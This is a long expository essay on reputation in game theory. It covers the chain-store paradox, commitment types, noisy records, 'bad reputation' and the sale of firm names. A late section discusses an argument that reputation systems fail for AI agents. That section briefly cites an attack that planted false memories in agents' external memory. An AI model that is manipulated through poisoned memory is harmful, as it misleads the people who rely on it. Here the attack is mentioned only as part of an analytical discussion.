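Rivals in the model treat a fight as a sign of strength, but other beliefs are also possible in equilibrium. Suppose there are only two towns, b is 0.5, and rivals initially believe the store is strong with probability 2/3. In another equilibrium, the first rival enters and both types of store give in. The second rival then stays out, but she would have entered after a fight because she would have taken it as a sign of weakness. No store fights in the first town, so this belief is never tested.

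Kreps and Wilson dismissed such beliefs as not sensible and required that fighting never make a store look weaker than giving in would. Under this condition, their equilibrium is the only one, except in some cases where the initial belief exactly equals a power of b, and ignoring differences in what players would do in situations that never arise. This prediction is much sharper than the folk theorem's, but it depends on how people interpret what they see, as with the clients who regard every suit as a fluke.

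Kreps and Wilson also suspected, though they had no proof, that an analyst could get almost any result by choosing the right small doubt. This is a larger problem, because game theory does not specify which doubts people have. Reputation is also unusually fragile in their model, since the store can destroy it by giving in once. They acknowledged that this fragility is part of what makes reputation so powerful.

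Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached similar conclusions by assuming a different doubt. In their model, rivals think the store may simply be following a rule, either to always fight or to always share the market. A store that always fights is a *commitment type*, which takes the same action regardless of the consequences. The commitment type and the ordinary store fit Rasmusen's distinction between tough-minded and reputation-minded sellers reasonably well, because the ordinary store acts for most of the series as if it were bound by the rule to fight, although only the commitment type fights in the last town.

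The stores in this model differ in how much they lose by fighting, and the rivals differ in what else they could do with their money, so some rivals might enter even if they expected a fight. An early rival has more reason to test the store because it might be one that always shares. If the store fights her, later rivals learn that it doesn't always share and become more cautious.

Milgrom and Roberts calculated how many rivals could enter before the rest gave up, if the store fought every one. In their example, a rival gets 1 from sharing the market, 0 from a fight, and always at least 0.75 from the alternative to entering. If rivals put the odds that the store is the commitment type rather than the ordinary one at 1 to 1,000, at most four enter. At odds of 1 to 1,000,000, at most nine do, and at 1 to 1,000,000,000, at most 14. These limits, too, don't depend on the number of towns.

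They also found that a store will pay more for a reputation if it can use it more often, either because more towns remain or because less time passes between them. The store's behavior depends on its current reputation and the number of towns left, so with the same reputation and five towns left, it behaves the same way whether it began with ten or a hundred.

Rivals need not even doubt the store's type themselves. Milgrom and Roberts gave an example with two rivals and three equally likely cases. In one, the store fights automatically. In the other two, the store is ordinary. It loses 0.2 by fighting, gets 0 by sharing and gets 1 if a rival stays out. Rivals get 0.8 by staying out, 1 by sharing and 0 if the store fights them. The early rival always knows the truth. The late rival knows it in one of the two ordinary cases, but in the other she cannot rule out the automatic fighter. An ordinary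 store doesn't know which of these two cases it is in.

If the ordinary store fights the early rival, it loses 0.2. Half the time, the late rival knows that the store is ordinary and enters anyway. The other half, the fight leaves her with even odds, so entering is worth only 0.5 to her, and she stays out. The store therefore expects 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 from fighting, compared with nothing if it shares. It will fight, so the early rival stays out, even when she knows that the store is ordinary and the store knows that she knows. Backward induction requires *common knowledge* of the store's type, which real competitors rarely have. Everyone must know the type, know that everyone else knows it, and so on without end.

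A fair objection to these answers is that they replace the original puzzle with another game. Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, agreed that incomplete information is often more realistic, but asked whether the store could deter anyone if its rivals knew its payoffs. He proposed that the store choose its response before it learns whether the rival has entered. If it fights seven rivals and the next nine stay out, those nine towns alone bring it 45, more than the 40 it would earn by sharing the market in every town.

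Trockel argued that the change of order is harmless, because the store's choice matters only if the rival enters. But the change also removes the moment that makes the threat to fight hard to believe, when the rival is already in town and the store would rather share. In his two-town example, the store plans to fight in the last town as well, and it loses nothing by this plan only because the last rival never enters. His version shows what a store could gain if rivals believed such a plan, but not that they should believe it.

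### When the rival has a reputation too

The store can gain from looking tough, and a rival who can enter again and again may also want the store to believe that she will never give up. Kreps and Wilson studied this case by adding a strong type of rival, who profits from entering even if the store fights her. A weak rival may then enter and accept losses for a while, hoping the store will think she is strong and give in.

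The result is a war of attrition. Suppose a = 1.5 and b = 0.5 for the weak types, and each side initially gives the other a 1-in-10 chance of being strong. In the continuous-time version of the model, the rival gives up at once with a probability of about 54 per cent. If she doesn't, both sides fight at a loss, and each becomes steadily more convinced that the other is strong. A weak side eventually gives up, but this can take up to nine-tenths of the available time.

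Fights are much less common if each rival has only one chance to enter and all the rivals are alike. A weak rival then has no later use for a reputation, so she usually stays out from the start. This fits Galanter's distinction between repeat players and one-shotters. A repeat player's readiness to bear losses works best against people who have no reason to bear them, while two repeat players can ruin each other.

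### Cooperation with a known end

The same backward induction applies to promises. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known number of rounds, both players betray in the last round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, or in any earlier one. In experiments, people often cooperate for some time anyway. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that selfish players could do this if one of them might be committed to playing tit-for-tat. Andreoni and Miller later tested this model in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

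Suppose Ann's partner, Bob, thinks there is a small chance that she is a tit-for-tat player. If Ann is an ordinary player and betrays him while he is cooperating, he knows at once that she doesn't play tit-for-tat, and both then betray in every remaining round. With many rounds left, Ann would lose far more than she gained from the betrayal, so she imitates tit-for-tat. Bob may suspect that she is only imitating it, but he also does better by cooperating, because if he betrays her, she will betray him in the next round.

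Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which either player betrays has an upper limit that does not depend on the length of the game. They also showed that betrayal happens only in the final rounds of an equilibrium if no other equilibrium is better for one player and no worse for the other. For the payoffs used earlier (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), their formula limits betrayal to the last 63 rounds if the probability of tit-for-tat is 1 in 10, and to the last 603 if it is 1 in 100. They noted that these limits are loose, so cooperation may last much longer.

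What the players are unsure about matters here too. If Bob is unsure only about how much Ann enjoys each outcome of a single round, and everyone knows that Bob is an ordinary player, they betray each other throughout. If each thinks the other might prefer mutual cooperation to betraying a cooperative partner, cooperation for most of the game is possible but not guaranteed. The possibility that Ann plays tit-for-tat supports cooperation more reliably, because it gives Bob a reason to expect that her next move depends on his last one.

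### What a last occasion leaves of the principle

The chain-store game is consistent with the principle that expected repetition gives a reason to protect a reputation, because the principle also requires later parties to take the act as a sign of what the agent will do to them. In the original game they can't, because they already know everything about the store that matters. This is the case where q is zero in the inequality for the suing firm. The store therefore has no reason to fight, even though it expects 19 more towns after the first, everyone can see what it does, and it does not discount the future. Kreps and Wilson give rivals something to learn about the store, and expected repetition then gives it a reason to fight.

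Their answer therefore supports the principle, because every fight the weak store is willing to start has to earn back its cost in later towns. The weak store is certain to fight when many towns are left, fights only sometimes when few are left, and never fights in the last one. A strong store does fight in the last town, because it gains from the fight itself, like an owner who sues because she would feel humiliated if she let a debtor off.

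A reputation can still be useful on the last occasion, even though it is no longer worth maintaining. In the worked example, if a store has fought in towns 18 and 19, its reputation has a two-thirds chance of keeping the last rival out. If she enters anyway, a weak store does better to share the market than to fight.

The retiring owner from the beginning is in this position. Suppose a suit would cost her final client $2,000 in legal fees on top of the $2,000 he owes. Compared with paying, he gains $2,000 if he withholds payment and she lets it go, and loses $2,000 if she sues, so he will pay if he thinks she is more likely than not to sue. He knows she is about to retire, so he has to judge how likely she is to sue out of spite. The suits she brought ten years ago are weak evidence of spite, because an owner who cared only about money would have brought them too. Her suits from the last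 few months are stronger evidence, since by then such an owner might have let some debts go. He may conclude that she is spiteful, and pay. If he doesn't pay and she isn't spiteful, she has no reputational reason to sue him.

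## When is a long future still not enough?

An owner with no plans to retire has no last client to worry about. If she is patient, the folk theorem allows an equilibrium in which her reputation for suing can be worth what the suits cost, but it also allows one in which clients dismiss every suit as a fluke and she stops suing. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) showed that a small doubt among clients about her type can rule out the second equilibrium.

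Suppose a long-lived player faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays once. Her *Stackelberg strategy* is the action she would most like to commit to, and her Stackelberg payoff is what she gets when opponents respond to that action in their own interest. If opponents see some chance, however small, that she is a commitment type who always takes this action, her average payoff in any equilibrium has a lower bound that approaches her Stackelberg payoff as her discount factor approaches 1. *Reputation with Analogical Reasoning* (Jehiel and Samuelson, 2011) describes this as roughly what she would get in a single game if she moved first and her opponent then responded.

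### Nine surprises

To see why, take a caterer whose customers decide how much to order before they know how careful she will be. The payoffs, but not the caterer example, come from Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*.

| | Large order | Small order |
|---|---|---|
| Caterer is careful | Caterer 2, customer 3 | Caterer 0, customer 2 |
| Caterer is careless | Caterer 3, customer 0 | Caterer 1, customer 1 |

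Whatever the size of the order, the caterer gets 1 more by being careless than by being careful. In a single dealing she is therefore careless, so the customer places a small order and she gets 1. If she could bind herself to be careful, she would get large orders and earn 2. A customer prefers to place a large order if he thinks the chance of careful work is above one half.

Suppose customers initially put the chance that she is the type who is always careful at 1 in 1,000, and everyone can see how she did her earlier jobs. She decides to be careful every time. Whenever a customer places a small order, he must have put the chance of careful work at one half or less. She is careful anyway, so by Bayes' rule the belief that she is the careful type at least doubles. After nine small orders, not necessarily in a row, that belief is at least 512 in 1,000, and every later customer places a large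 order.

At worst, she earns 0 from her first nine customers and 2 from each one after that, an average of 2 × d⁹. This comes to 1.83 if d is 0.99 and 1.98 if d is 0.999. If d is 0.9, it is only 0.77, and the guarantee is useless, because she can secure 1 by always being careless.

Kreps and Wilson's limit on the number of fights comes from the same arithmetic, but they also had to assume that rivals interpret a fight sensibly. Levine and Fudenberg's argument covers every equilibrium without that assumption, because customers always thought careful work possible and so can use Bayes' rule to interpret it. The argument does require the caterer to stay in business through the nine surprises, and customers to see each one, recognise it as careful work and remember it.

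### When one failure can end the game

The calculation for the suing firm ignored the risk that a suit might bankrupt it. Suppose d is 0.9, so that a reputation with later clients is worth 9 × $2,000 = $18,000, and the rest of the business is worth $60,000. Spending $3,000 to sue a penniless client then brings a net gain of $15,000. But if the suit also has a 20 per cent chance of closing the firm, the owner could lose both the reputation and the rest of the business, worth $78,000 together. The expected loss is $15,600, which is more than the gain, so the owner should drop the suit.

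In *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit*, Luo (2024) studies games in which the players' actions affect whether the game continues. One is a chain-store game with no fixed end. In each period it survives, the store gets 2 if the rival stays out, 1 if it shares the market and 0 if it fights. The rival gets 0, 1 and −1 respectively. As an illustration, we give the store a 99 per cent chance of surviving a period in which the rival stays out, but only a 5 per cent chance if the rival enters, whether the store fights or shares. The store doesn't discount the future. If it deters every rival, it can expect a total of 2 × 0.99/0.01 = 198.

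The store may get far less. Suppose the first rival enters because she thinks the store is almost certainly an ordinary one that will share, and it does share. If it survives, later rivals stay out, because they now expect it to fight and would all enter if it ever failed to. If it had fought the first rival, they would have taken it for a commitment type and also stayed out. The store has a one-in-twenty chance of surviving, so sharing is worth 0.05 × (1 + 198) = 9.95 and fighting is worth 0.05 × 198 = 9.9. The store therefore shares. This is an equilibrium, and it gives the store about 10 instead of 198. One fight would have convinced every later rival that the store was a commitment type, but the store was unlikely to survive to benefit, and later rivals would stay out even if it shared.

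Luo proves a general version of this. When the commitment type is very unlikely, there are survival rates at which the long-lived player gets almost nothing in one equilibrium and an arbitrarily high payoff in another.

The guarantee is restored if two conditions both hold. First, the store must prefer fighting to sharing after accounting for how each affects its survival, assuming that sharing would permanently destroy its reputation. Second, rivals with the same belief about the store's type must act the same way. In the example, once the store shares, everyone knows it is ordinary, and nothing can change that belief. All later rivals must then act alike, and in equilibrium they can only do so by entering. Sharing is now worth about 0.05 and fighting is still worth 9.9, so even an ordinary store would fight, and the first rival stays out.

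The condition on survival can easily fail. If the store had a 90 per cent chance of surviving each time it shared but a 4 per cent chance of surviving a fight, sharing with every rival would be worth 9 and fighting the first one would be worth 7.9. The condition on beliefs is more debatable. Luo defends it as a way to exclude equilibria in which rivals change their behaviour for reasons unrelated to payoffs. But it also excludes rivals who would let a store recover from one lapse, as real rivals might.

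In another application, a regime wants a reputation for punishing failed rebels. A rebel gains 1 if the revolt succeeds and loses c if it fails. The regime falls if the share of people who revolt reaches the regime's strength. When that strength varies only slightly and rebels can observe it almost exactly, the regime secures its commitment payoff if its average strength is above 1/(1 + c). Below that level, it falls almost at once. If c is 1, raising average strength from 0.49 to 0.51 takes a regime from hardly any expected life to a long one, however patient it is.

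### When the record is noisy

Now suppose customers can see whether a party went well but not how careful the caterer was. Parties go well 90 per cent of the time when she is careful and 60 per cent when she is not.

If everyone knew that she was an ordinary caterer, her average payoff in equilibrium could not exceed about 1.67, by a formula that Cripps and colleagues give for this game. They report that Levine and Fudenberg later extended their guarantee to noisy records, so a patient caterer whose type is in doubt gets close to 2 in every equilibrium. But that average is calculated as of the day she opens, and Cripps and colleagues proved that customers will almost surely find out eventually that she is ordinary.

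The reason is easiest to see in equilibria where a caterer's behaviour depends only on her current reputation. If customers were sure that even an ordinary caterer would be careful today, they would learn nothing about her type from a bad party. She would then lose nothing by being careless, so she would be careless. An ordinary caterer must therefore be careless at least some of the time, so her parties go badly more often than a careful type's would. Over a long enough series of parties, customers learn from this difference that she is ordinary.

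A high reputation makes this temptation worse. If customers are 99 per cent sure that she is the careful type, one bad party can lower that only to 96 per cent. If they are 50 per cent sure, it can fall to 20 per cent. If customers had a perfect record of what she did, a single lapse would expose her completely, so a reputation could last for ever.

A reputation survives the noise only if it is for behaviour that is already an equilibrium in a single dealing, which rules out a reputation for bearing a cost one would rather avoid. This doesn't contradict Levine and Fudenberg, because a sufficiently patient caterer keeps her reputation for long enough that its eventual loss hardly affects her average payoff, though it hurts the customers who come late.

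Cripps and colleagues suggest that lasting reputations need a source of new uncertainty. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 10*, describes a model by Mailath and Samuelson that has one. A firm is either competent or inept, only a competent firm can make an effort, and from time to time a new owner of unknown type takes over. Suppose the chance of a new owner is 10 per cent in each period, and half of all new owners are competent. Customers then always put the chance that the firm is competent between 5 and 95 per cent, so a bad result always does some damage to its reputation. If effort costs the firm little enough, there is an equilibrium in which a competent firm always makes an effort.

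Reputation works best when the firm changes hands sometimes but not every period. If it never changes hands, the equilibrium in which it makes an effort disappears, because after a long run of good results customers would be so sure of the firm that it could safely slacken, and they can foresee this. If it changes hands every period, there is no effort either, because customers can't learn anything about the current owner from the firm's record.

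### When observers forget or simplify

The caterer's nine surprises count only if customers remember them. If they can see just her last three jobs, the argument guarantees only that their belief will rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 8 in 1,000, which is far too little. Her reputation could still be valuable if customers thought that an ordinary caterer was hardly ever careful, because three careful jobs would then be strong evidence. But the argument no longer guarantees that her reputation will be valuable, however patient she is.

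The rule that impatience and the risk of closing are interchangeable can also fail when records are limited. Luo notes that in Pei's work, where the available record depends on how people play, the two have different effects, and the result depends on which becomes negligible first.

Observers who learn crudely can even make a reputation more valuable. Jehiel and Samuelson assume that short-lived players know how often each type takes an action on average, but not how its behaviour varies with circumstances. One of their examples is a government deciding whether to audit taxpayers.

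| | Taxpayer cheats | Taxpayer is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Government audits | Government 4, taxpayer −2 | Government 3, taxpayer −1 |
| Government does not audit | Government 0, taxpayer 4 | Government 4, taxpayer 0 |

Taxpayers are indifferent between cheating and honesty when the chance of an audit is 80 per cent. With fully rational taxpayers, the government averages 3.2 and gains nothing from being able to commit itself. The simpler taxpayers assume that the audit rate is fixed, which lets the government do better while keeping its overall rate close to 80 per cent. It audits when its record would lead them to cheat, and saves the expense when its record would lead them to be honest. A very patient government then averages almost 4. The taxpayers' beliefs may never settle on the truth, because the government has no fixed audit rate for them to learn.

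### When looking good makes an agent useless

So far, the agent has wanted a reputation for something its customers also want. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) describes a case in which the agent's wish to look good destroys all the value of the relationship.

A motorist's car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. The motorist gains 1 from the right repair and loses 2 from the wrong one. (Any figures work as long as the loss is larger than the gain.) An honest mechanic has the same payoffs as his customer. A bad mechanic always replaces the engine. Later motorists see which repairs he has done but not which repairs the cars needed.

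If there are no bad mechanics, an honest one does the right repair every time and everybody hires him. Suppose instead that motorists think there is a 1 per cent chance that he is bad. An honest mechanic replaces half the engines he sees and a bad one replaces them all, so each replacement doubles the odds that he is bad. A single tune-up proves that he is honest. Motorists will hire him as long as they think the chance that he is bad is below two-thirds. That chance is 56 per cent after seven replacements in a row and 72 per cent after eight, so an eighth would end his business.

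An honest mechanic has replaced seven engines in a row, and his next customer really needs a new one. If he replaces the engine, he gains 1 now and nothing afterwards. If he does a tune-up, he loses 2 now but clears his name, and can gain 1 from every later customer. The tune-up is better for him if his discount factor is above 0.75.

The eighth motorist can work out that an honest mechanic will give her a tune-up and a bad one will give her a new engine, whatever is wrong with her car. Either way the repair is right only half the time, and she expects to lose 0.5, so she doesn't hire the mechanic. A seventh engine would therefore already end his business, so an honest mechanic faces the same temptation after six. The same reasoning applies to each earlier motorist, back to the first, so nobody ever hires him.

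The problem here is caused by patience. If the mechanic's discount factor were 0.7, he would fit the eighth engine and accept the consequences. Motorists could therefore trust him, and the chance that his first eight customers all need engines is only 1 in 256. The patient mechanic has a reason to protect his reputation because he cares more about the future, as the principle implies, but he has to do the wrong repair to protect it.

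The result that nobody hires the mechanic assumes that motorists always hire one who has proved his honesty. Wolitzky explains that without this assumption motorists may sometimes hire the mechanic, but his average payoff still approaches zero as he becomes more patient.

Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, found that in all such cases customers can choose not to deal with the agent, and any behaviour that would make them want to deal with him might look like that of a bad type. They also suggest that this applies to advice from doctors and stockbrokers. Letting motorists find out whether earlier repairs worked does not solve the problem unless the information is perfectly accurate.

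It would help if some mechanics always did the right repair, whatever the effect on their reputation. With these payoffs, motorists would always hire a mechanic if they thought there was more than a one-third chance that he was one of these. A small chance is usually not enough, though 1 in 1,000 was enough for the caterer, because an ordinary honest mechanic still has to distinguish himself from the bad ones. Ely and Välimäki also found that the losses are avoidable when customers also care about the long run, so a garage with regular customers may be safe.

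Forgetting isn't much of a remedy either. According to *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory*, if motorists see only a few recent periods, they never learn enough to change their decisions, so reputation does neither harm nor good. If they see many, reputation is harmful again, partly because one motorist's refusal to hire leads to further refusals. No intermediate length of memory lets them learn something useful without tempting the mechanic.

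### When others cannot see the commitment

A motorist who stays away learns nothing about the mechanic, and a similar problem can arise whenever players move in turn. Levine and Fudenberg had to weaken their result for such games because different policies can look the same to an observer. Suppose the caterer's customers can choose not to order, and they don't order because they believe she is careless. Even if she is very careful, nobody will see any evidence of it, so their belief never changes and any number of customers can stay away.

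The chain store doesn't have this difficulty. A rival who stays out learns nothing about the store's policy, but the store wants her to stay out, and if she enters she will see what it does. A hidden policy is a problem only when the response that hides it also hurts the agent. Levine (2021) observes in *The Reputation Trap* that a bad name is then hard to escape, because few people want to deal with someone who has one. A single unlucky event can affect how others treat an agent for a very long time.

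Even a binding contract is less effective if others might misread it. Suppose the retiring owner can pay $100 for a contract that hands her last invoice to a lawyer whom she cannot call off. As before, she would lose $1,000 by suing, and the client will pay his $2,000 if he thinks she is more likely than not to sue. He checks whether she has bought the contract and gets the right answer 95 per cent of the time.

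If he is certain that she will sign, he will treat a report that she hasn't as a mistake, and pay. But then she can save the $100 by not signing, so he would be wrong to be certain. If he is certain that she won't sign, he will ignore a report that she has, so signing would waste her money. There is also an equilibrium in which she signs with a probability of 95 per cent. He always pays if he hears that she has signed, and pays about 94 per cent of the time if he hears that she hasn't. She expects about $1,891, almost as much as the $1,900 she would get if he could read the contract himself. A little noise therefore need not cost her much, but the theory doesn't guarantee that they will reach this equilibrium rather than the one in which she never signs.

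### Does the same agent come back?

All these models assume that a record belongs to somebody. In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue that this assumption fails for AI agents, meaning language models that use tools to carry out tasks such as booking travel or managing investments. Several groups have proposed registers and ratings to help people decide which unfamiliar agents to trust, but Hu and colleagues think such systems cannot work for agents as they do for people.

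One account lists eight conditions for reputation to work. The agent must keep the same identity, behave consistently, meet the same parties repeatedly and lose something when its reputation suffers. A new identity must be hard to get. Both the agent and the community must remember what happened, and others must be able to observe the agent's behavior and learn from seeing offenders punished. Humans meet most of these conditions automatically because they have bodies.

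An AI agent consists of a model, its instructions, its tools and a store of memories, and its operator can replace any of these while keeping the name. New instructions can give the agent a very different character. The model's internal parameters normally stay fixed while it is in use, so a bad experience does not change them, and outsiders can tamper with its external memory. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that planted false memories with a success rate of 98.2 per cent. An operator can also easily copy an agent, or delete it and start again under a new name. Hu and colleagues conclude that ratings would track a label rather than whatever determines the agent's behaviour, and that reputation is "structurally inapplicable".

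The argument about changing parts does not fully support that conclusion. Restaurants also change owners and cooks without changing their names, and in Mailath and Samuelson's model occasional changes are what sustain a reputation. The value of ratings depends on how often changes happen. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden change after each job, there is a 90 per cent chance that the agent from the last job is still there, and a 35 per cent chance that the agent from ten jobs ago is. Recent ratings would then be useful and old ones much less so. If the chance of a change is close to 100 per cent, ratings are worthless, as Hu and colleagues say. They give evidence that changes are common and often silent, but not that they are frequent enough to make ratings worthless.

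Hu and colleagues also require more than the theory does when they say that an agent must itself suffer from a bad reputation. In the models, the prospect of later losses only has to influence somebody's choices, and that could be the company that selects the agent's instructions and collects its fees. They accept that today's services generally have an operator whom others can hold responsible, but they reply that responsibility becomes harder to trace as agents delegate to other agents, and that some agents have no operator at all. Their examples are abandoned agents that are still running and agents on blockchains that already control their own funds, and they expect such cases to become more common. But this reply covers only agents without an operator whom others can hold responsible.

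An agent's record can be informative even if the agent is not sensitive to losses. An agent whose settings never changed, and which did the same thing whatever losses followed, would be the kind of commitment type that Fudenberg and Levine had to assume. Its record would predict its behaviour unusually well, and people could use one copy's record to predict how all the others would behave. They could also use bad ratings to avoid the agent, even though the ratings would not improve its conduct.

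A more serious problem arises when people can get new names cheaply. A good name is worth protecting only to the extent that people treat its holder better than they treat strangers. A seller who charges $110 for a product that costs $100 to make might stay honest to keep earning the extra $10. But if a free new name let him charge $110 again immediately, he could cheat every customer and lose nothing. To deter him, buyers would have to pay newcomers less until they had proved themselves, or a new name would have to cost at least $100, the amount he saves by cheating once.

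Hu and colleagues grant that large deposits could make starting again unprofitable, but they count this as economic regulation rather than reputation. They would prefer to monitor agents continuously and tie each agent's identity to its exact settings, so that any change triggers a new evaluation and resets its reputation. Monitoring could partly replace reputation. But a reputation that resets when the agent changes is still a reputation, and it would supply the continuity they say is missing.

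## Can successors, a community or one's later selves supply the future?

If the retiring owner closes her firm, she has no reputational reason to sue her last client. But she may be able to sell the firm instead. A buyer will want to know whether its clients pay their bills, and that depends partly on what those clients hear about this case.

### A name for sale

Kreps, who had worked with Wilson on the chain-store problem, took up this possibility in his 1990 chapter "Corporate Culture and Economic Theory". He separated a firm's name from the people who run it. Itoh (2016), in *A Retrospective*, explains that in this theory the firm is an intangible name, which matters only if a series of short-lived owners make decisions under it and each has a reason to keep its reputation good.

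Suppose a decorating firm gets a new owner every January. Clients pay in advance, and she then chooses whether to do proper or shoddy work. Proper work earns her $10,000 and leaves her clients $10,000 better off. Shoddy work earns her $20,000 and costs them $10,000. If nobody hires her, nobody gains or loses anything. (The 2016 study notes titled *Kreps (1990)* use the same payoffs, with 1 standing for $10,000.) An owner with only one year and nothing to sell at the end of it would do shoddy work, so nobody would hire her.

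Now suppose that clients will hire any firm whose name has no shoddy work behind it, and that owners can sell the name. Ruth buys it for $15,000 in January and plans to sell it to Sam for the same price in December. If she does proper work, she earns $10,000 and gets her $15,000 back, so she ends the year $10,000 ahead. If she does shoddy work, she earns $20,000 but is left with a worthless name, so she is only $5,000 ahead. She therefore does proper work for clients she will never see again. Sam is willing to pay because he will be in the same position next year, with a buyer of his own.

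The price of the name has to be more than $10,000, which is what an owner gains by cheating. If the name cost only $5,000, Ruth would come out $10,000 ahead by doing honest work and $15,000 ahead by doing shoddy work.

Kreps's argument does not fix the price of the name, but we can work it out if we assume that buyers bid until they expect no profit. The price then equals one year's honest earnings plus the discounted resale price, or $10,000/(1 − d), where d is the yearly discount factor. If d is 0.5, the price is $20,000. Selling at that price a year from now is worth $10,000 today, exactly what Ruth would gain by cheating. So owners who stay for one year do proper work if d is at least 0.5, which is also the threshold for a single owner who runs the firm for ever. Selling the name lets a departing owner collect her share of the firm's future under later owners, but it adds nothing to that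 future.

The same reasoning applies to threats. If news that the retiring owner had let her last client off would lower the price of her firm by more than $1,000, she should sue him. But if she has already contracted to sell at a fixed price, only the buyer will benefit from the suit. The buyer will also pay for her record only if clients expect him to sue as she did.

There must also be no last buyer of the firm's name, or at least nobody must know in advance who it will be. If everyone knows that Sam will close the decorating firm after his year, clients expect shoddy work from him and don't hire him. He therefore won't pay Ruth for the name, and she has no reason to do proper work either.

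Even then, clients may believe that a clean name means nothing, just as they may dismiss every lawsuit as a fluke. In *Observable Reputation Trading*, Hakenes and Peitz (2006) consider it a shortcoming of the model that the firm's name is worthless in some equilibria.

Kreps was mainly interested in employment. A contract can't cover everything that might happen in a long job, so workers often have to let the employer decide how to handle the unexpected. They can hold the employer to a reputation for fairness only if they can tell afterwards whether it acted fairly. According to Itoh, Kreps saw corporate culture as a set of principles that gives both sides a shared understanding of what counts as fair. An employer might follow its principles even when doing so loses money and an exception would be harmless, because workers could not tell a harmless exception from an abuse.

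### Why clients must not see every sale

Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, distinguishes between expecting an agent to *do* something and believing an agent to *be* something. Kreps's clients expect certain behavior from any owner of a clean name. The economist Steven Tadelis studied clients who want to know what kind of owner they are dealing with. The trade in names is more puzzling in his case, because the old owner's successes seem to be no evidence of what the new owner is like.

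Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, found that names are still valuable even if clients can't see when a name is sold. In *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, Tadelis (2002) asked how such sales affect owners' effort. In his model, each seller works for two periods. Some sellers are good and often succeed. The others are opportunists, who succeed only if they make an effort they would rather avoid. Clients pay in advance, and a seller who fails can drop her name and start again under a new one.

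Suppose the world lasts two years and a successful job is worth $10,000 to the client. Half of all sellers are good and succeed 80 per cent of the time. The rest are opportunists, who try hard enough in the first year to succeed 40 per cent of the time. The older sellers then retire, and those who succeeded sell their names to newcomers. Good newcomers and opportunists are equally likely to buy one. In the second year, opportunists make no effort because there is no third year.

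In the second year, clients will estimate a 58 per cent chance that someone with a successful name is good. For someone with a new name, the chance is 37.5 per cent, which is below one half because some of the people with new names failed last year. Clients therefore pay $4,667 for work under a successful name and $3,000 for work under a new one. A newcomer will pay the difference, $1,667, for a successful name.

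A young seller who succeeds in the first year keeps her name and earns $1,667 more in the second. A seller about to retire can sell her name for the same $1,667. Both have the same reason to make an effort, so Tadelis calls their incentives "ageless". If names could not be sold, the older opportunists would make no effort.

These clients know that some successful names have new owners, so they pay less for all successful names. If every seller had to keep her own name and opportunists made the same effort, a success would mean a 67 per cent chance that the seller was good, not 58 per cent. Clients can't tell which names have changed hands. If they could, they would ignore the record of any name that had just been sold, so newcomers would have no reason to buy one and retiring sellers would have no reason to work. *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* concludes that the market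 for names can collapse if sales become public, so it may be better for society if owners remain anonymous. A client might prefer to know who owns the firm he is about to hire, yet be worse off if all clients knew this about every firm.

Public sales would be less of a problem if only good sellers bought good names, since a sale would then be reassuring. Tadelis showed that this can't happen in his model. If only good sellers bought successful names, such a name would command a high premium. *Tadelis (2001)* (2016), another set of study notes, explains that opportunists would then value the name more than good sellers do, because opportunists have worse prospects without it than good sellers, who can expect to earn names of their own.

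Hakenes and Peitz reached a different result for doctors' practices in Germany. Patients there almost certainly notice when they have a new doctor, but practices with many privately insured patients, who pay higher fees, still sell at a premium. A guidebook estimates that 30 per cent of these patients leave after a change of doctor. In Hakenes and Peitz's model, patients know how good their own doctor is but nothing about other doctors.

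Suppose a medical practice earns an extra €20,000 a year from its private patients. A bad doctor who buys the practice will collect this income for about a year before the patients realise he is bad and leave. A good doctor will keep them for much longer, so he is willing to pay more, even though he could gradually attract such patients elsewhere. Good doctors therefore buy from good doctors, and patients who see a change of doctor have reason to stay. This happens because the buyer gets a list of patients who will soon discover how good he is, rather than a name that impresses strangers. But the model treats quality as fixed, so it shows only that a reputation can survive a visible sale, not that a doctor close to retirement will take more trouble over her patients.

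Trade in names also has drawbacks. In the example above, a success brings a young seller a premium of $1,667 when names can be sold. If names could not be sold and opportunists made the same effort, the premium would be $1,905. *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation* (Marvel and Ye, 2008) found a similar effect in a model with no final period. Firms got the full value of their reputation when they sold it but earned smaller premiums while they were working, and once future income was discounted, everyone was worse off.

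Some owners may be able to sell to their own junior colleagues instead of a stranger. In *Something to Prove*, Bar-Isaac (2004) considered a senior professional with a reputation so well established that clients can't count on her to keep making an effort when she works alone. If she hires juniors whose ability is uncertain, the firm has to prove itself again. The juniors work for their own reputations and for the chance to take over, and she works for the firm's reputation because she hopes to sell the firm to them. Hiring juniors would therefore supply the new uncertainty that Cripps and colleagues thought a lasting reputation needed.

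### Trading with strangers

A traveller buying a carpet has no business to hand on, and neither she nor the seller expects to meet the other again. But both will deal with other people, who may hear how they behaved. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), the economist Kandori found that a community can sustain cooperation even if its members know only what has happened to them personally.

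Suppose four traders pair off at random each week and play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0). They can't recognise each other and never hear about other people's dealings. Each trader cooperates until somebody betrays her, and from then on she betrays everyone.

If Ann betrays Bob in the first week, she gets 5 instead of 3. In the second week, there is a one-in-three chance that she meets Bob again, and they betray each other. Otherwise, she betrays Carol or Dan while Bob betrays the other, after which all four traders always betray and Ann gets 1 a week. On average, she does better to cooperate if her weekly discount factor is at least about 0.69. With the same partner every week, 0.5 would be enough. She has to be more patient when partners change because it takes longer for her betrayal to lead others to betray her. In a larger community,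 it will usually take longer still.

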